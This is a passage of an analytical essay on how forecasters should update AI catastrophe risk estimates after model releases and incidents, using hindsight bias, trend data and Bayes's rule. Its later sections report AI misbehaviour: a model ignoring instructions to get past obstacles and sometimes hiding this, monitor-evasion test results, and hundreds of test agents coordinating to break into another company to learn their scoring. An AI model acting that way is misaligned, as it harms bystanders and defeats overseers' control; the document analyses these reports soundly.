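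Fischhoff and Beyth also studied people's memory of their own forecasts. Before President Nixon's visits to China and the Soviet Union in 1972, students gave probabilities for fifteen possible outcomes of each trip, such as a meeting with Mao. After the trips, the researchers unexpectedly asked them to recall these probabilities. For events they now believed had happened, about three quarters of the students generally remembered giving higher probabilities than they actually had. The share was 67% after two weeks and 84% after three to six months.

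The distortion could be large. On the line that Fischhoff and Beyth fitted to the typical answers, a student who had given an event a 20% chance and later believed it had happened would remember giving it about 61%. The effect was weaker for events that had not happened, and only 57% of students generally remembered their estimates for these as lower than they had been. The CIA's Center for the Study of Intelligence found that these results matched intelligence analysts' experience, and remarked that analysts rarely appear, or allow themselves to appear, very surprised by events.

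This kind of memory error makes the update to a risk estimate too small. In the GPT-6 example, someone who gave the outcome 20% should raise their risk estimate by 32 points. If they remember giving it 61%, they will raise the estimate by only about 16 points and think they have followed the rule, and if they remember being certain, they will not raise it at all.

Later evidence on hindsight bias is more mixed than the bias's reputation suggests. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in an online atlas of replication studies, lists three attempts to repeat Fischhoff's work. Chen and colleagues (2021) repeated his second experiment with 890 people and found a clear effect. The other two attempts, from 2024 and 2025, also looked at symptoms of depression, and the atlas records both as failures.

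In an experiment in *Pragmatic, constructive, and reconstructive memory influences on the hindsight bias*, people gave the actual outcome an average probability of 61% under hindsight instructions and 50% under foresight instructions. Those who began with hindsight still lowered their estimates by almost ten points when they switched, so at least some people can set an outcome aside when asked, although Fischhoff's students could hardly do it.

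Writing down a prediction may not remove the feeling of having known the outcome all along. Rubin discusses a 2026 study by Blank and colleagues on preregistration, in which researchers publish their hypotheses before they collect data. The study found no support for the idea that preregistration protects researchers against hindsight bias. A forecaster doesn't need that protection if they have a record of their earlier estimate and use it instead of the feeling.

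### What date, and whose expectation

People who say they saw a capability coming often mean that they expected it eventually. Suppose that in February 2026 a forecaster was sure that a model of a certain strength would appear within a year, and thought each month equally likely. Because the forecaster was already sure, learning only that the model appeared that year could not change their risk estimate. But they gave it a one in six chance of appearing in the first two months, so by the limit in the previous section, a release that early could multiply the estimate by as much as six.

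Whether an early date should raise the estimate depends on the period the estimate covers. A capability that arrives ten months early affects an estimate of catastrophe by 2030, because more of the dangerous period then falls before the deadline. An estimate of catastrophe at any time may change much less, unless the forecaster thinks the lost months would have made the world safer.

The answer also differs from person to person. Employees who have used a model for weeks before its announcement learn nothing about its abilities on release day, because they have already updated. Outsiders who follow benchmarks, the standard tests for comparing models, may have a good forecast but can't be certain, and most of the public has no good forecast. Peter Wildeford, a professional forecaster, estimated in his review *GPT-5* that about 98% of ChatGPT's users were on the free tier. GPT-5 was a bigger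 improvement for them than for specialists, who had already used the best models of the previous months and found GPT-5 unexciting.

Public surprise and expert boredom are therefore poor evidence of whether a particular forecaster expected a release. Companies also choose what to release. One reader of Ryan Greenblatt's revision, discussed below, suggested that OpenAI had aimed for a small, cheap model that would match its competitors without alarming anyone. If so, GPT-5 would be better evidence of OpenAI's commercial plans than of the limits of its technology.

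### GPT-5, August 2025

Wildeford's own model had predicted a 50% time horizon of 2 hours 54 minutes for GPT-5, with a 90% interval from 1.4 to 4.4 hours. METR's figure of 2 hours 17 minutes fell well inside that interval. Wildeford gave the prediction in a footnote after METR's result was out, so on its own it counts as a trend with an error range rather than a forecast recorded beforehand. GPT-5 also advanced about as much as the trend implied on the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath, and it did not beat xAI's Grok 4 on the reasoning puzzles of ARC-AGI. He called GPT-5 "very on-trend" and kept his median date for artificial general intelligence at 2033.

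His interval was also wide enough that GPT-5 could have counted as "on trend" while being several months ahead of the trend or behind it. The top of the interval was about three times the bottom, or 1.65 doublings. The time horizon was doubling about every 135 days in 2025 and about every 210 days over the longer record, so the interval covered between seven and eleven months of progress.

Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, looked at much the same evidence and changed his mind. At the start of 2025, he gave about a 25% chance that AI would be able to fully automate AI research and development by the start of 2029. In Redwood's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), he lowered that to about 15%. He also lowered his probability for the start of 2033 from 50% to 45%.

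He had thought it plausible that progress in 2025 would be much faster than before, because companies were greatly expanding reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for success on tasks. In that case, a model might have reached a 50% time horizon of eight hours by August. GPT-5's time horizon was almost two doublings short of that. Progress had been faster than the long-run average, but the speed-up might have come from a single jump with OpenAI's earlier model o3.

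His two figures for 2029 determine a likelihood ratio. Odds of 25 to 75 are 0.333, and odds of 15 to 85 are 0.176. Dividing the second by the first gives

0.176 / 0.333 ≈ 0.53

So Greenblatt's revision makes sense if he thought the events of 2025 were about half as likely in a world where AI research is fully automated by 2029 as in one where it is not. For 2033, the same calculation gives a ratio of 0.82, which is much weaker evidence.

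The previous section's formulas also show how seriously he must have taken the faster path. If the outcome to watch for was "much faster progress in 2025", its absence lowered his probability by *p*(*a* − *b*), or 10 points, to *b*, or 15%. If he had given the faster path a 25% chance, *a* must have been 55%. If he had given it 40%, *a* was 40%. Even if fast progress in 2025 had made automation by 2029 certain, he must have given it at least a 12% chance. This reduces a year of evidence to one yes-or-no outcome, but it explains how an on-trend model can justify a sizeable change. GPT-5 matched the most probable forecast but fell short of a less probable one that had contributed 10 points to his earlier 25%.

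Greenblatt's 25% is partly from memory, although he had discussed the case for very fast progress in an earlier post. If hindsight distorted his memory, it probably moved the figure towards what happened, so the true reduction may have been slightly larger.

An on-trend result is also evidence against the possibility that progress was about to stall. Greenblatt took the year's results as evidence for "continued pretty fast progress over a longer period". He thought one could reasonably argue that this should raise the 2033 figure, but that the absence of a fast jump outweighed it. Steady progress over a long period makes 2033 more likely but does little for 2029, which may be why his 2033 figure moved less.

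Wildeford and Greenblatt may disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Wildeford also wrote that GPT-5 was strong evidence against ultrafast progress through reinforcement learning, because such progress should have produced a jump in the model's capabilities. If he had considered that a real possibility, ruling it out should have moved his expected date a little later, unless the evidence against a stall offset this. A commenter on his review argued that an on-trend result would also move the median date later, though perhaps only very slightly. Such a result narrows the spread of possible dates, and because the long tail of late dates usually puts the average later than the median, narrowing the spread around the same average would bring the median closer to it.

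In the comments on *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), one reader who had doubted that language models would be enough for advanced AI became less sceptical after seeing how well GPT-5 did at hacking. Another came to expect faster progress because they thought a modest release from OpenAI would encourage more companies to compete. Neither relied mainly on METR's figure, so knowing that it was on trend was not enough to work out how much they should update.

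### Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, two months after its previous best model, Claude Opus 4.6. It published safety findings at the same time, but those are separate news from the model's capability. To measure capability, Anthropic reported its models' scores on a version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which is maintained by the research institute Epoch AI and combines many benchmarks into one number. Anthropic used a different mix of tests, including internal ones, so its scores cannot be compared directly with Epoch's.

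Anthropic's earlier models had followed a nearly straight line, and Mythos Preview was above it. To estimate how much the rate of progress had changed, Anthropic fitted one slope to the models before a chosen breakpoint and another to the models after it. The estimate depends heavily on which breakpoint is chosen.

| Breakpoint | Earlier slope, points a year | Later slope, points a year | Ratio |
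|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 15.5 | 28.8 | 1.86 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15.7 | 67.4 | 4.28 |

*Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* takes its title from the larger ratio, since two months at 4.28 times the old speed is 8.6 months of ordinary progress. It also reads the scores off Anthropic's graph, at about 153 for Opus 4.6 and 161 for Mythos Preview, a gain of 8 points that would previously have taken about six months. A second reading, from a later graph, gave a gain of 7 points, or a little over five months of progress at the old speed.

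With the later breakpoint, the new slope depends mainly on the gap between two models, so a small change in dates changes it a lot. Eight points in two months is about three times the old rate. If Anthropic had announced the same model a month later, the new rate would have been about twice the old one. According to the article, the announcement may have come unusually early in the model's development, because Anthropic did not plan a general release and so had less testing to finish before announcing it.

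The distance from the old line is a steadier measure because it doesn't require a second slope. In the system card for Claude Opus 4.7, a technical report released with the model nine days after Mythos Preview, Anthropic put Mythos Preview about 5.8 points above the line through its earlier models. At that line's slope of 13.6 points a year, Mythos Preview was about five months early. Opus 4.7 was only one point above the line, which Anthropic considered within the trend's error. Mythos Preview was nearly six times as far above it, so it probably surprised people who had been extrapolating Anthropic's scores. The article's writer, who had published a forecast of the pace of progress shortly before, admits to having "completely failed to anticipate this".

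Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of companies' claims about language models, thought the model was not far off trend on the Epoch index. The technology writer Ramez Naam tried to convert Anthropic's scores to Epoch's public scale and got a less impressive result. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* questions the conversion, because Naam used a Claude model to do it and at least one older model's score did not match the published one. But it concedes that Anthropic may train its models more heavily for its own internal tests, which would exaggerate the gain. Both readings can be right, because a model can be well above its own company's previous trend and still close to the industry's, particularly if a competitor was ahead of that company before.

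In May 2026 METR added an early version of Mythos Preview to its chart in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, with a 50% time horizon of at least 16 hours, but warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it had. The article had converted the jump in the index into a time horizon of 87 hours. Opus 4.6 had a time horizon of about 12 hours, which would have grown to between 17 and 19 hours by April at an ordinary doubling time of three to four months. METR's result is compatible with both the ordinary trend and the 87-hour extrapolation, so it gives a forecaster almost no help in choosing between them.

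The better-supported view is that Mythos Preview arrived early, perhaps by four to seven months on Anthropic's own measure, and that one model was not enough to show whether the trend had changed. Anthropic said it did not know whether the faster rate would continue. The article described the jump as probably an outlier, perhaps because Anthropic had trained a larger kind of model than before. *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) reported that its forecasters' expected dates for advanced AI had become only slightly earlier.

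A risk estimate should depend on the probability the forecaster gave to a model this strong by April, not by September. Someone who assumed steady progress with a narrow error range gave this a low probability. Someone who expected occasional jumps when a company trained a much larger model may have given it 20% or 30%, and so has less to add to their risk estimate.

### GPT-6 Astra, September 2026

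OpenAI began to release GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. Thirteen months earlier, GPT-5 had scored 150 on the public Epoch index. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* used data up to December 2025 to estimate that the best score was rising by about 15 points a year. At that rate, a forecaster starting from GPT-5's score would have predicted about 166 for September 2026. Epoch AI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported a score of 167 for the new model. On this measure Astra was about a month early, which is a trivial difference for a forecast made from data nine months old.

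Scores on individual benchmarks changed much more abruptly. ARC-AGI-3 tests whether a model can work out the rules of unfamiliar interactive environments, all of which humans can solve. When the ARC Prize Foundation released it in March 2026, the best score by a leading model was about 0.5%. Claude Opus 5 scored 30% in July. In September, Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard software around the model, according to the foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. It scored 99.9% on the same day with software that used OpenAI's features for managing long contexts.

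Scores on FrontierMath Tier 4, Epoch AI's hardest set of mathematics problems, rose almost as much. The best score was about 5% in July 2025. Astra reached 97.6%, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). Between the two results, Epoch AI corrected the problems and reduced the set from 50 to 43, so the scores aren't from exactly the same test.

The same progress can produce a steady rise in a combined index and sudden jumps on single tests. Models score close to zero on a hard test until they are nearly good enough for it. A modest further improvement may then let them solve most of the problems, after which the test has little left to measure. The index rises more smoothly because it relies on different tests at different stages. A forecaster could thus predict the index to within a point or two and still be badly wrong about when models would do well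 on a particular test.

This matters because people usually react to a new model's results rather than to an index. When a model solves problems that no model could solve in the spring, the index's steady trend makes the result seem inevitable afterwards. Someone who did not forecast an ARC-AGI-3 score in March cannot fairly claim in October to have expected 62.7%. They also cannot claim to have foreseen 99.9% unless they had said which software the test would use. The Epoch trend gives them good reason to say only that Astra's general level was foreseeable.

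Which of these should set *p* depends on why the forecaster worries. If their risk estimate depends on general ability, Astra was close to the most probable outcome and should change the estimate little. If they believe that learning unfamiliar rules is what AI systems still need to become dangerous, ARC-AGI-3 is the relevant test, and *p* is the probability they gave to a result like this by September. METR does not seem to have published a time horizon for Astra by early October 2026, so forecasters cannot yet use the measure that people used most for GPT-5 to decide between these views.

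### What panels of forecasters expected

Surveys are better evidence of what informed people expected than trends are, because surveys record people's answers before the event. A trend can predict a result even if few people believed the trend.

Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares survey forecasts for 2025 with the results. The median forecast was about right for FrontierMath and for RE-Bench, a test of AI research tasks, and fairly close for two other benchmarks, one for software engineering and one for computer use. On Cybench, which tests hacking skills, the median was 20 percentage points too low. Epoch AI guessed from the reasons some respondents gave that this was partly because people had considered how hard the test sounded instead of extending the existing trend.

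Forecasts for 2026 look worse. The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys AI scientists, people in industry and policy researchers, with superforecasters and members of the public for comparison. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* covers the survey round from April and May 2026, in which panelists predicted the best 80% time horizon at the end of the year. The median forecasts were between 3.4 and 3.5 hours, but the best measured value was already 3.1 hours in May.

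Those medians, if treated as a forecast from May onwards, imply growth of about a tenth in more than seven months. The UK's AI Security Institute had estimated in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026) that METR's 80% time horizon was doubling every 4.2 months. The horizon would reach about 11 hours by the end of December at that rate, and would still pass six hours at the slower historical rate of one doubling every seven months.

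Some panelists must have answered before they could have seen the May figure, so this comparison is too harsh on them. They still made a large timing error, because they expected roughly what METR measured in May to arrive by the end of December, more than half a year too late in a forecast for the same calendar year.

In *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* (2026), which covers an earlier round of the survey on AI research and development, the Forecasting Research Institute judged that the median expert was substantially underestimating progress on benchmarks. Some experts well above the median may have foreseen the 2026 results, but the finding rules out the idea that informed people in general had expected them.

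Extrapolation therefore predicted these releases better than the people who later called them predictable. A simple extrapolation of the Epoch index came within about a point of Astra, and GPT-5 fell within Wildeford's interval, though Mythos Preview was early even by Anthropic's own trend line. The median panelist expected slower progress than the extrapolations implied, so many well-informed people have a real surprise to account for. They should use the probability they actually gave, even if someone else's extrapolation was right.

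Forecasters who trusted the trend may also need to raise their risk estimates, because they could not have been certain that it would continue through 2026. Someone who gave it an 80% chance of continuing, and held the conditional estimates from the GPT-6 example, would still raise their risk estimate by eight percentage points when Astra arrived on schedule. They would need other evidence to raise it further.

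## Separating the capability from the other news in a release

When a developer announces a model, outsiders often learn what it can do and also how it behaved in testing, how well its safeguards held and what the developer decided to do about any problems. Over the following weeks, they see how competitors, politicians and the public respond. A forecaster who predicted the capability closely may still be surprised by the other evidence.

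The forecaster can keep these apart by listing the pieces of news and estimating each one's likelihood ratio and how probable it was beforehand. The table does this for an imaginary release and a forecaster whose risk estimate was 10%.

| What the forecaster learns | Probability if catastrophe is coming | Probability if it is not | Overall probability beforehand | Likelihood ratio | Risk estimate after this piece alone |
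|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model passes a stated capability test | 96% | 80% | 82% | 1.2 | 11.8% |
| Testers catch it breaking rules to finish tasks | 40% | 20% | 22% | 2 | 18.2% |
| Its safeguards hold up in outside testing | 56% | 70% | 69% | 0.8 | 8.2% |
| The developer limits the release | 15% | 20% | 20% | 0.75 | 7.7% |

The four ratios multiply to 1.44, which raises the estimate from 10% to 13.8%. The capability would probably make the headlines, but on its own it would add less than two points, while the rule-breaking on its own would add eight. A forecaster who remembered only that "the new model" had raised their estimate might raise it again for the next equally capable model, even if that model followed the rules.

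Multiplying the ratios is correct only if the pieces of news are independent given whether catastrophe is coming. They often share a cause. For example, a developer may limit a release because the model is so capable, so the limited release partly repeats what the test score had already shown. To avoid counting a fact twice, the forecaster can take the pieces in order and ask how probable each one was given those already counted. A second newspaper's account of the same test result then has a ratio of one.

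### Anthropic's assessment of Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic did some of this sorting when it announced Mythos Preview in April 2026. Under its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets rules for managing catastrophic risks, Anthropic publishes regular risk reports. When it releases a significantly more capable model, it must also explain how the model changes the latest report's analysis. At the time of the announcement, the most capable model in the latest report was Claude Opus 4.6.

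Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview assesses each kind of danger separately. The company called the risk of catastrophe from known chemical and biological weapons "very low but not negligible" and the risk from novel ones low, and thought neither risk had changed much. It also concluded that the model could not compress two years of AI progress into one, though it was less confident of this than it had been for any earlier model.

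Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) covers the risk that a misaligned model with wide access inside an organisation tampers with the organisation's systems or decisions, for example by altering the results of safety research, and so makes a later disaster more likely. Anthropic assessed separately whether the model would attempt this and whether an attempt would succeed.

Earlier models had shown no signs of consistently pursuing harmful goals, which was part of the case that Mythos Preview, trained in a similar way, probably would not either. Anthropic gave this argument less weight than before because the jump in capability from Opus 4.6 was larger than between previous releases. In Anthropic's tests, Mythos Preview seemed the best-aligned model the company had released, but it sometimes ignored instructions in order to get past a technical obstacle. In fewer than 0.0002% of the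 outputs that Anthropic's automated monitoring covered, it was also dishonest about this or made it harder to notice.

The evidence on whether Mythos Preview could hide its actions was mixed. In one test, models try to complete a secret side task without a monitor noticing. Earlier models had almost never succeeded while writing out long reasoning, but Mythos Preview succeeded about 3.8% of the time. However, it was worse than Opus 4.6 at keeping a password secret through a long conversation and at taking an action at a chosen low rate, a skill that could help a misaligned model avoid detection.

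Anthropic had also made a technical error that gave the scoring software access to the model's written reasoning in about 8% of reinforcement learning episodes. This may have affected how openly the model reasons. The same error had affected the training of Opus 4.6.

Anthropic concluded that the overall risk from Mythos Preview was "very low, but higher than for previous models". In an earlier report on the same kind of danger, it had called the risk "very low but not negligible". Anthropic compared Mythos Preview to an experienced mountain guide, who is more careful than a novice but takes clients on more dangerous climbs. The model behaved better than its predecessors, but it could do more and Anthropic's staff gave it more freedom.

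An outside forecaster would have given these findings very different probabilities. The capability came some months ahead of Anthropic's own trend. The recklessness was less surprising, because Opus 4.6 had behaved similarly. The training error was news about the developer, and it should also have changed the forecaster's view of Opus 4.6, which people were already using.

Anthropic also gave something close to a conditional estimate, though without numbers. It expected to assess a higher risk for a much more capable model that behaved like Mythos Preview. Anyone who agreed and expected such a model should have included that higher risk in their forecast in April.

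In the original version of its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), published on 7 April, Anthropic said it had an "achievable path" to keeping risks low. On 10 April it narrowed this to a path to significant improvement, at least on the kinds of misbehaviour it had found in Mythos Preview. A reader who had lowered their risk estimate because of the original claim should then have reversed part of that reduction.

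### The Hugging Face break-in

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. On 20 July OpenAI found that the attackers were probably its own agents, which it had been testing for hacking skills (*OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, 2026). METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had exchanged messages on an unauthorised board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. METR thought their main motive was to learn how the test's scoring worked.

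The incident combines evidence about the agents' skill, their behaviour and OpenAI's ability to contain them. Anyone who had followed the trend in hacking tests had reason to expect the skill. One published prediction came fairly close to describing the behaviour. In its April update, Anthropic warned that its own test environments might be misconfigured in ways that would let a model as skilled as Mythos Preview escape. It thought that if a model tried to copy itself out of the company, the most likely cause would be that it had gone to extremes to get around an obstacle in a task. But it considered such an extreme violation unlikely, gave no probability, and was writing only about its own model.

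Anthropic had been more optimistic about coordination, arguing that if information prompting misbehaviour spread to hundreds of copies of a model over a few days, somebody would probably come across it, provided that safeguards like its own were in place. At OpenAI, hundreds of agents did coordinate, and the company identified them only after the victim had gone public. This is a reason to rely less on similar arguments elsewhere, though it does not refute Anthropic's, because OpenAI's safeguards may have been different.

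A reader of the April update might therefore have given a 50% chance that an agent under test would get into another company's systems during 2026, and a 5% chance that hundreds of agents would cooperate to do so. By the limit on a rise, the first event could at most double their risk estimate, while the second could multiply it by as much as twenty. Any event is improbable if it is described in enough detail, so the description should include only what matters to the risk. The victim's name does not matter, but the unauthorised cooperation probably does, because Anthropic's case for safety depended partly on such cooperation being difficult.

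How much the break-in should change an estimate also depends on how the forecaster thinks a catastrophe would happen. Someone who mainly fears models with hidden long-term goals learned little from agents that were trying to understand a scoring system. The likelihood ratio should be higher for someone who fears models recklessly pursuing ordinary tasks, because an attack on a bystander for the sake of a test is much closer to that danger.

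### More incidents, but not independent ones

Anthropic began reviewing its own test transcripts on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's disclosure, according to a letter to the company published by Rep. Casar's office. On 30 July it reported three cases in which Claude models had gained access to real computer systems without authorisation. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that a misconfiguration in another company's test environment had given the models internet access. Anthropic later found a fourth case, from January, in transcripts missed by its first search, which had covered about 141,000.

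All three cases stemmed from one misconfiguration, so they are not independent evidence. After the first case, the other two add almost no information about how often test environments leak. They do show that the models misused their access more than once, so their likelihood ratios might be slightly above one. A forecaster who started at 10% and used a ratio of two for the first case and 1.1 for each of the others would end at 21%. Using a ratio of two for all three would give 47%, which is too high.

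The disclosures were not independent either, since OpenAI's announcement seems to have prompted Anthropic's search. That search made further announcements more likely even if break-ins had not become more common. The earliest of Anthropic's first three cases dated from April and had gone unnoticed for about three months. The burst of news in July and August is therefore poor evidence that incidents were becoming more frequent that summer.

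### From "very low" to "low"

Anthropic did not change its rating of misalignment risk at first. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 5*, gives the rating as "very low, but higher than for models released before Mythos Preview". Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, dated 24 July, reports no new worrying signs in the model's alignment, but the company had started its review of the transcripts only the day before.

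Three weeks later Anthropic raised the rating to "low" in its August risk report. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 repeated the new rating on 1 September, before Claude Opus 5.5 was released later that month. Anthropic attributed the change to greater uncertainty after the disclosures about how models had behaved in cybersecurity tests, not to a new capability. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that the company had an internal model that appeared stronger than Mythos but did not plan to release it.

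According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic added that its own arguments "likely still support" the old rating. The Next Web concluded that the change reflected uncertainty and not new evidence, but the two are hard to separate. Suppose someone is 99% sure that a company's safety argument is sound, and puts the risk at 0.1% if it is and 5% if it isn't. Their overall estimate is about 0.15%. If a series of incidents lowers their confidence in the argument to 95%, the estimate rises to about 0.35%. They still think the argument is probably right, but their estimate has more than doubled because the incidents were evidence about how far to trust it.

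An outsider who had already raised their estimate in July because of the incidents should not raise it again by the same amount because of the rating. The rating adds only what Anthropic knew and the outsider did not. It also covers much less than a typical risk estimate, which includes other companies and future models. And a label of one or two words is easy to get wrong. In June, Anthropic (2026) corrected an earlier system card whose summary listed the alignment risk as "low" when the body listed it as "very low".

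According to The Next Web, the August report also revealed that Mythos Preview had run for about two weeks without the filters that block dangerous requests about biology. This failure matters most for estimates of the risk that people will misuse AI. For estimates of the risk from misaligned AI, it matters mainly as evidence of how well Anthropic notices its own mistakes.

### Reassuring evidence and what developers publish

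Good behaviour in a test is weak evidence of safety if a misaligned model would also have behaved well. Mythos Preview might have recognised that it was being tested, so Anthropic suppressed the model's internal representations of test situations and ran some of the tests again. According to Anthropic, the model then cooperated with misuse somewhat more often, but its deception and power-seeking changed little. The test results are therefore still some evidence of safety. Anthropic relied more on its monitoring of real work inside the company, where the model was not being tested.

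The absence of a disaster is also reassuring, but only slightly. Mowshowitz argues in *Claude Opus 4.8* that this does little to offset the underlying rise in risk as models become more capable. The rule of probability also limits how far the estimate can fall. If a forecaster at 10% was 99% sure that the next month would pass without a disaster, a quiet month cannot bring their estimate below 9.1%.

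Bad news can be reassuring if the forecaster had expected worse. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz calls the August report a "moderately positive update" overall. He had expected mistakes at least as bad as those it described, and had not expected Anthropic to disclose them all. His judgment is conditional on the company not leaving out the worst.

That condition matters because developers choose much of what they publish, and a clean report is weaker evidence of safety if the developer may have hidden a problem. Suppose that testing finds a serious problem 60% of the time if catastrophe is coming and 30% of the time if it is not. If the developer publishes everything, a clean report lowers a 10% risk estimate to 6%. If the developer hides half of the problems it finds and issues clean reports in those cases, a clean report lowers the estimate only to 8.4%. A published problem raises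 the estimate to 18% under either policy, as long as the developer is equally likely to hide a problem whether or not catastrophe is coming.

Outside reviewers can reduce this problem. METR examined the February risk report's section on automated research in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026). It did not object to how Anthropic presented the evidence, but thought the argument overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it. The review did not cover Mythos Preview. Anthropic removed some passages from the public version of its April update, but said that some external reviewers would be able to read them. Members of Congress, however, complained in a letter from Rep. Casar's office that the company was unwilling to provide information they had requested about its incidents.

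### When the public reaction changes the risk

Alexander thinks dramatic events are very important for coordination. His example is the allegations against the film producer Harvey Weinstein. Hollywood insiders already knew that sexual abuse was widespread, and many knew about Weinstein in particular. But the abuse was not common knowledge, which requires that everyone knows a fact, knows that everyone else knows it, and so on. A campaign against abuse needs many supporters, and people hesitate to join one that might lose, because the abusers could retaliate. After the allegations, people who wanted to act could see that others were ready to join them, and the MeToo campaign began. Alexander thinks terrorist attacks and pandemics caused by laboratory leaks have the same effect.

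He concludes that activists should make use of such moments, while forecasters should barely change their estimates. That is reasonable for an estimate of something a campaign cannot alter, such as the past rate of abuse in Hollywood. But the risk of an AI catastrophe depends partly on what people do next. If an incident leads governments or companies to take precautions they would not otherwise have taken, the risk changes, and the estimate should change with it. Anthropic's search of its transcripts may be a small example. The company could have found the January case months earlier, but it started looking only after OpenAI's disclosure.

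A forecaster should adjust only for the part of the reaction they did not expect. Suppose that, just after an incident, someone gives a 30% chance to a strong response from governments. They put the risk of catastrophe at 6% with such a response and 16% without it, so their overall estimate is 13%. That estimate falls seven points if the response comes and rises three if it does not. Someone with the same two conditional estimates who had been 90% sure of the response would already be at 7%, and would drop only one point when it came.

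If the first person's estimate was 10% before the incident, the incident would raise it to 13% and the response would then lower it to 6%. A consistent forecaster can therefore be less worried after an alarming event, even though the event itself was bad news about the technology.

The response can also make things worse. Alexander blames the shock of the September 11 attacks for an overreaction that included the invasion of Iraq. He also describes how, after the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed, people told effective altruists, whose movement tries to do good as efficiently as possible, that companies need strong boards and that someone should challenge a deceptive chief executive early. After OpenAI's board tried to remove its chief executive, they heard instead that strong boards are dangerous and that nobody should make such accusations without conclusive proof. A frightened government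 might likewise slow AI development or start a crash programme of its own, so a forecaster needs a separate conditional estimate for each response.

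## Changes that can be predicted, and their limits

A forecaster can often predict which way their estimate will move. The newspaper reader who was 99% sure of an election result, for example, expected a small rise, balanced by a small chance of a large fall. The same is often true of evidence that doesn't settle the question. Carlsmith gives the example of someone who is 90% sure that a candidate will win an election and is about to watch a debate. If winning the debate is correlated with winning the election, this person should expect the candidate to win the debate, and so expect to become more confident.

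Carlsmith gives no further figures, but suppose the candidate has an 80% chance of winning the debate if he is going to win the election and a 30% chance if he is going to lose it. His overall chance of winning the debate is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.3, or 75%. By Bayes's rule, a debate win raises the viewer's estimate that he will win the election from 90% to 0.72 / 0.75, or 96%, and a loss lowers it to 0.18 / 0.25, or 72%. The viewer's estimate therefore has a 75% chance of rising 6 points and a 25% chance of falling 18, so the expected change is zero.

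### Evidence tends to favour the truth

On average, new evidence raises the probability that a person gives to whichever hypothesis is true. A forum post, *the principle of predicted improvement*, named this result, which the post's writer had conjectured and Mark Sellke proved. The economists Francetich and Kreps had already proved it in *Bayesian Inference Does Not Lead You Astray... On Average* (2014). They noted that it follows from a theorem that I. J. Good published in 1965 and credited to Turing. None of the economists and statisticians they asked had known of the result, though none found it surprising.

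The forum post uses the principle to answer a puzzle from the philosopher A. J. Ayer. Why should people run an experiment if they expect, on average, to give every hypothesis the same probability afterward as before? The post's answer is that they can expect to give more probability to the true hypothesis, even though they don't yet know which one it is.

Hart and Rinott (2020), in *Posterior Probabilities*, have a very short proof. Let *r* be the present estimate of catastrophe, and let *q* be a value the estimate might take after some evidence. Bayes's rule gives

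P(estimate becomes q | catastrophe is coming) = (q / r) × P(estimate becomes q)

If catastrophe is coming, later estimates above *r* are therefore more likely than the forecaster thinks, and estimates below *r* are less likely. The average later estimate is then higher than *r*, unless the evidence is irrelevant and the estimate never moves. The same argument applied to the probability of safety shows that the average later estimate is below *r* if catastrophe is not coming.

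In the debate example, if the candidate is going to win the election, the viewer's later estimate averages 0.8 × 96% + 0.2 × 72%, or 91.2%. If he is going to lose, it averages 0.3 × 96% + 0.7 × 72%, or 79.2%. The viewer doesn't know which average applies. Weighting the two averages by the viewer's current probabilities of a win and a loss, 90% and 10%, gives 90%, as conservation of expected evidence requires.

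The principle holds on average, but the most likely piece of evidence can still point the wrong way. Francetich and Kreps describe Alice, who thinks there is a 10% chance that her die is loaded. A fair die shows a five on one throw in six, and the loaded one would show it on one throw in five. If the die is loaded, there is still an 80% chance that her next throw will not be a five, which would lower her estimate to 9.6%. A five would raise it to 11.8%. Her estimate would rise on average to 10.06%, slightly closer to the truth, but the next throw will probably lower it.

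### Why a sceptic should usually expect to grow calmer

Someone who puts the risk of AI catastrophe at 10% thinks it is probably not coming, and if it is not, evidence will lower their estimate on average. Carlsmith concludes that people who think catastrophe unlikely should generally expect to worry less over time. He compares them to a scientist who does not believe in God and should expect to die with even less faith than she has now, because God will probably never appear to her in a tower of flames.

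A sceptic about AI risk may expect subtler kinds of reassuring evidence. Carlsmith's examples include another AI winter (a period when progress and investment largely stop), a better understanding of how models work internally, better methods of overseeing systems more capable than people, and a continued absence of deception. If the sceptic is right, some of these should occur.

Repeated increases in worry are therefore a warning sign. How serious a sign depends on the kind of evidence. Suppose that each piece of news has a two-thirds chance of pointing towards the truth, whatever the earlier news was. Bad news then has a likelihood ratio of two and good news a ratio of one half. A forecaster who starts at 10% should give three pieces of bad news in a row a probability of

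0.1 × 8/27 + 0.9 × 1/27 ≈ 6%

and three pieces of good news in a row a probability of 27%. The bad news would take the estimate to 47%, and the good news would take it to 1.4%.

A forecaster whose estimate has gone up three times may simply be in the 6% case. If the evidence was as strong as they thought, they should now take the danger very seriously. But they should also ask whether the news was really that unexpected, because a first estimate that was too low would produce the same run of increases.

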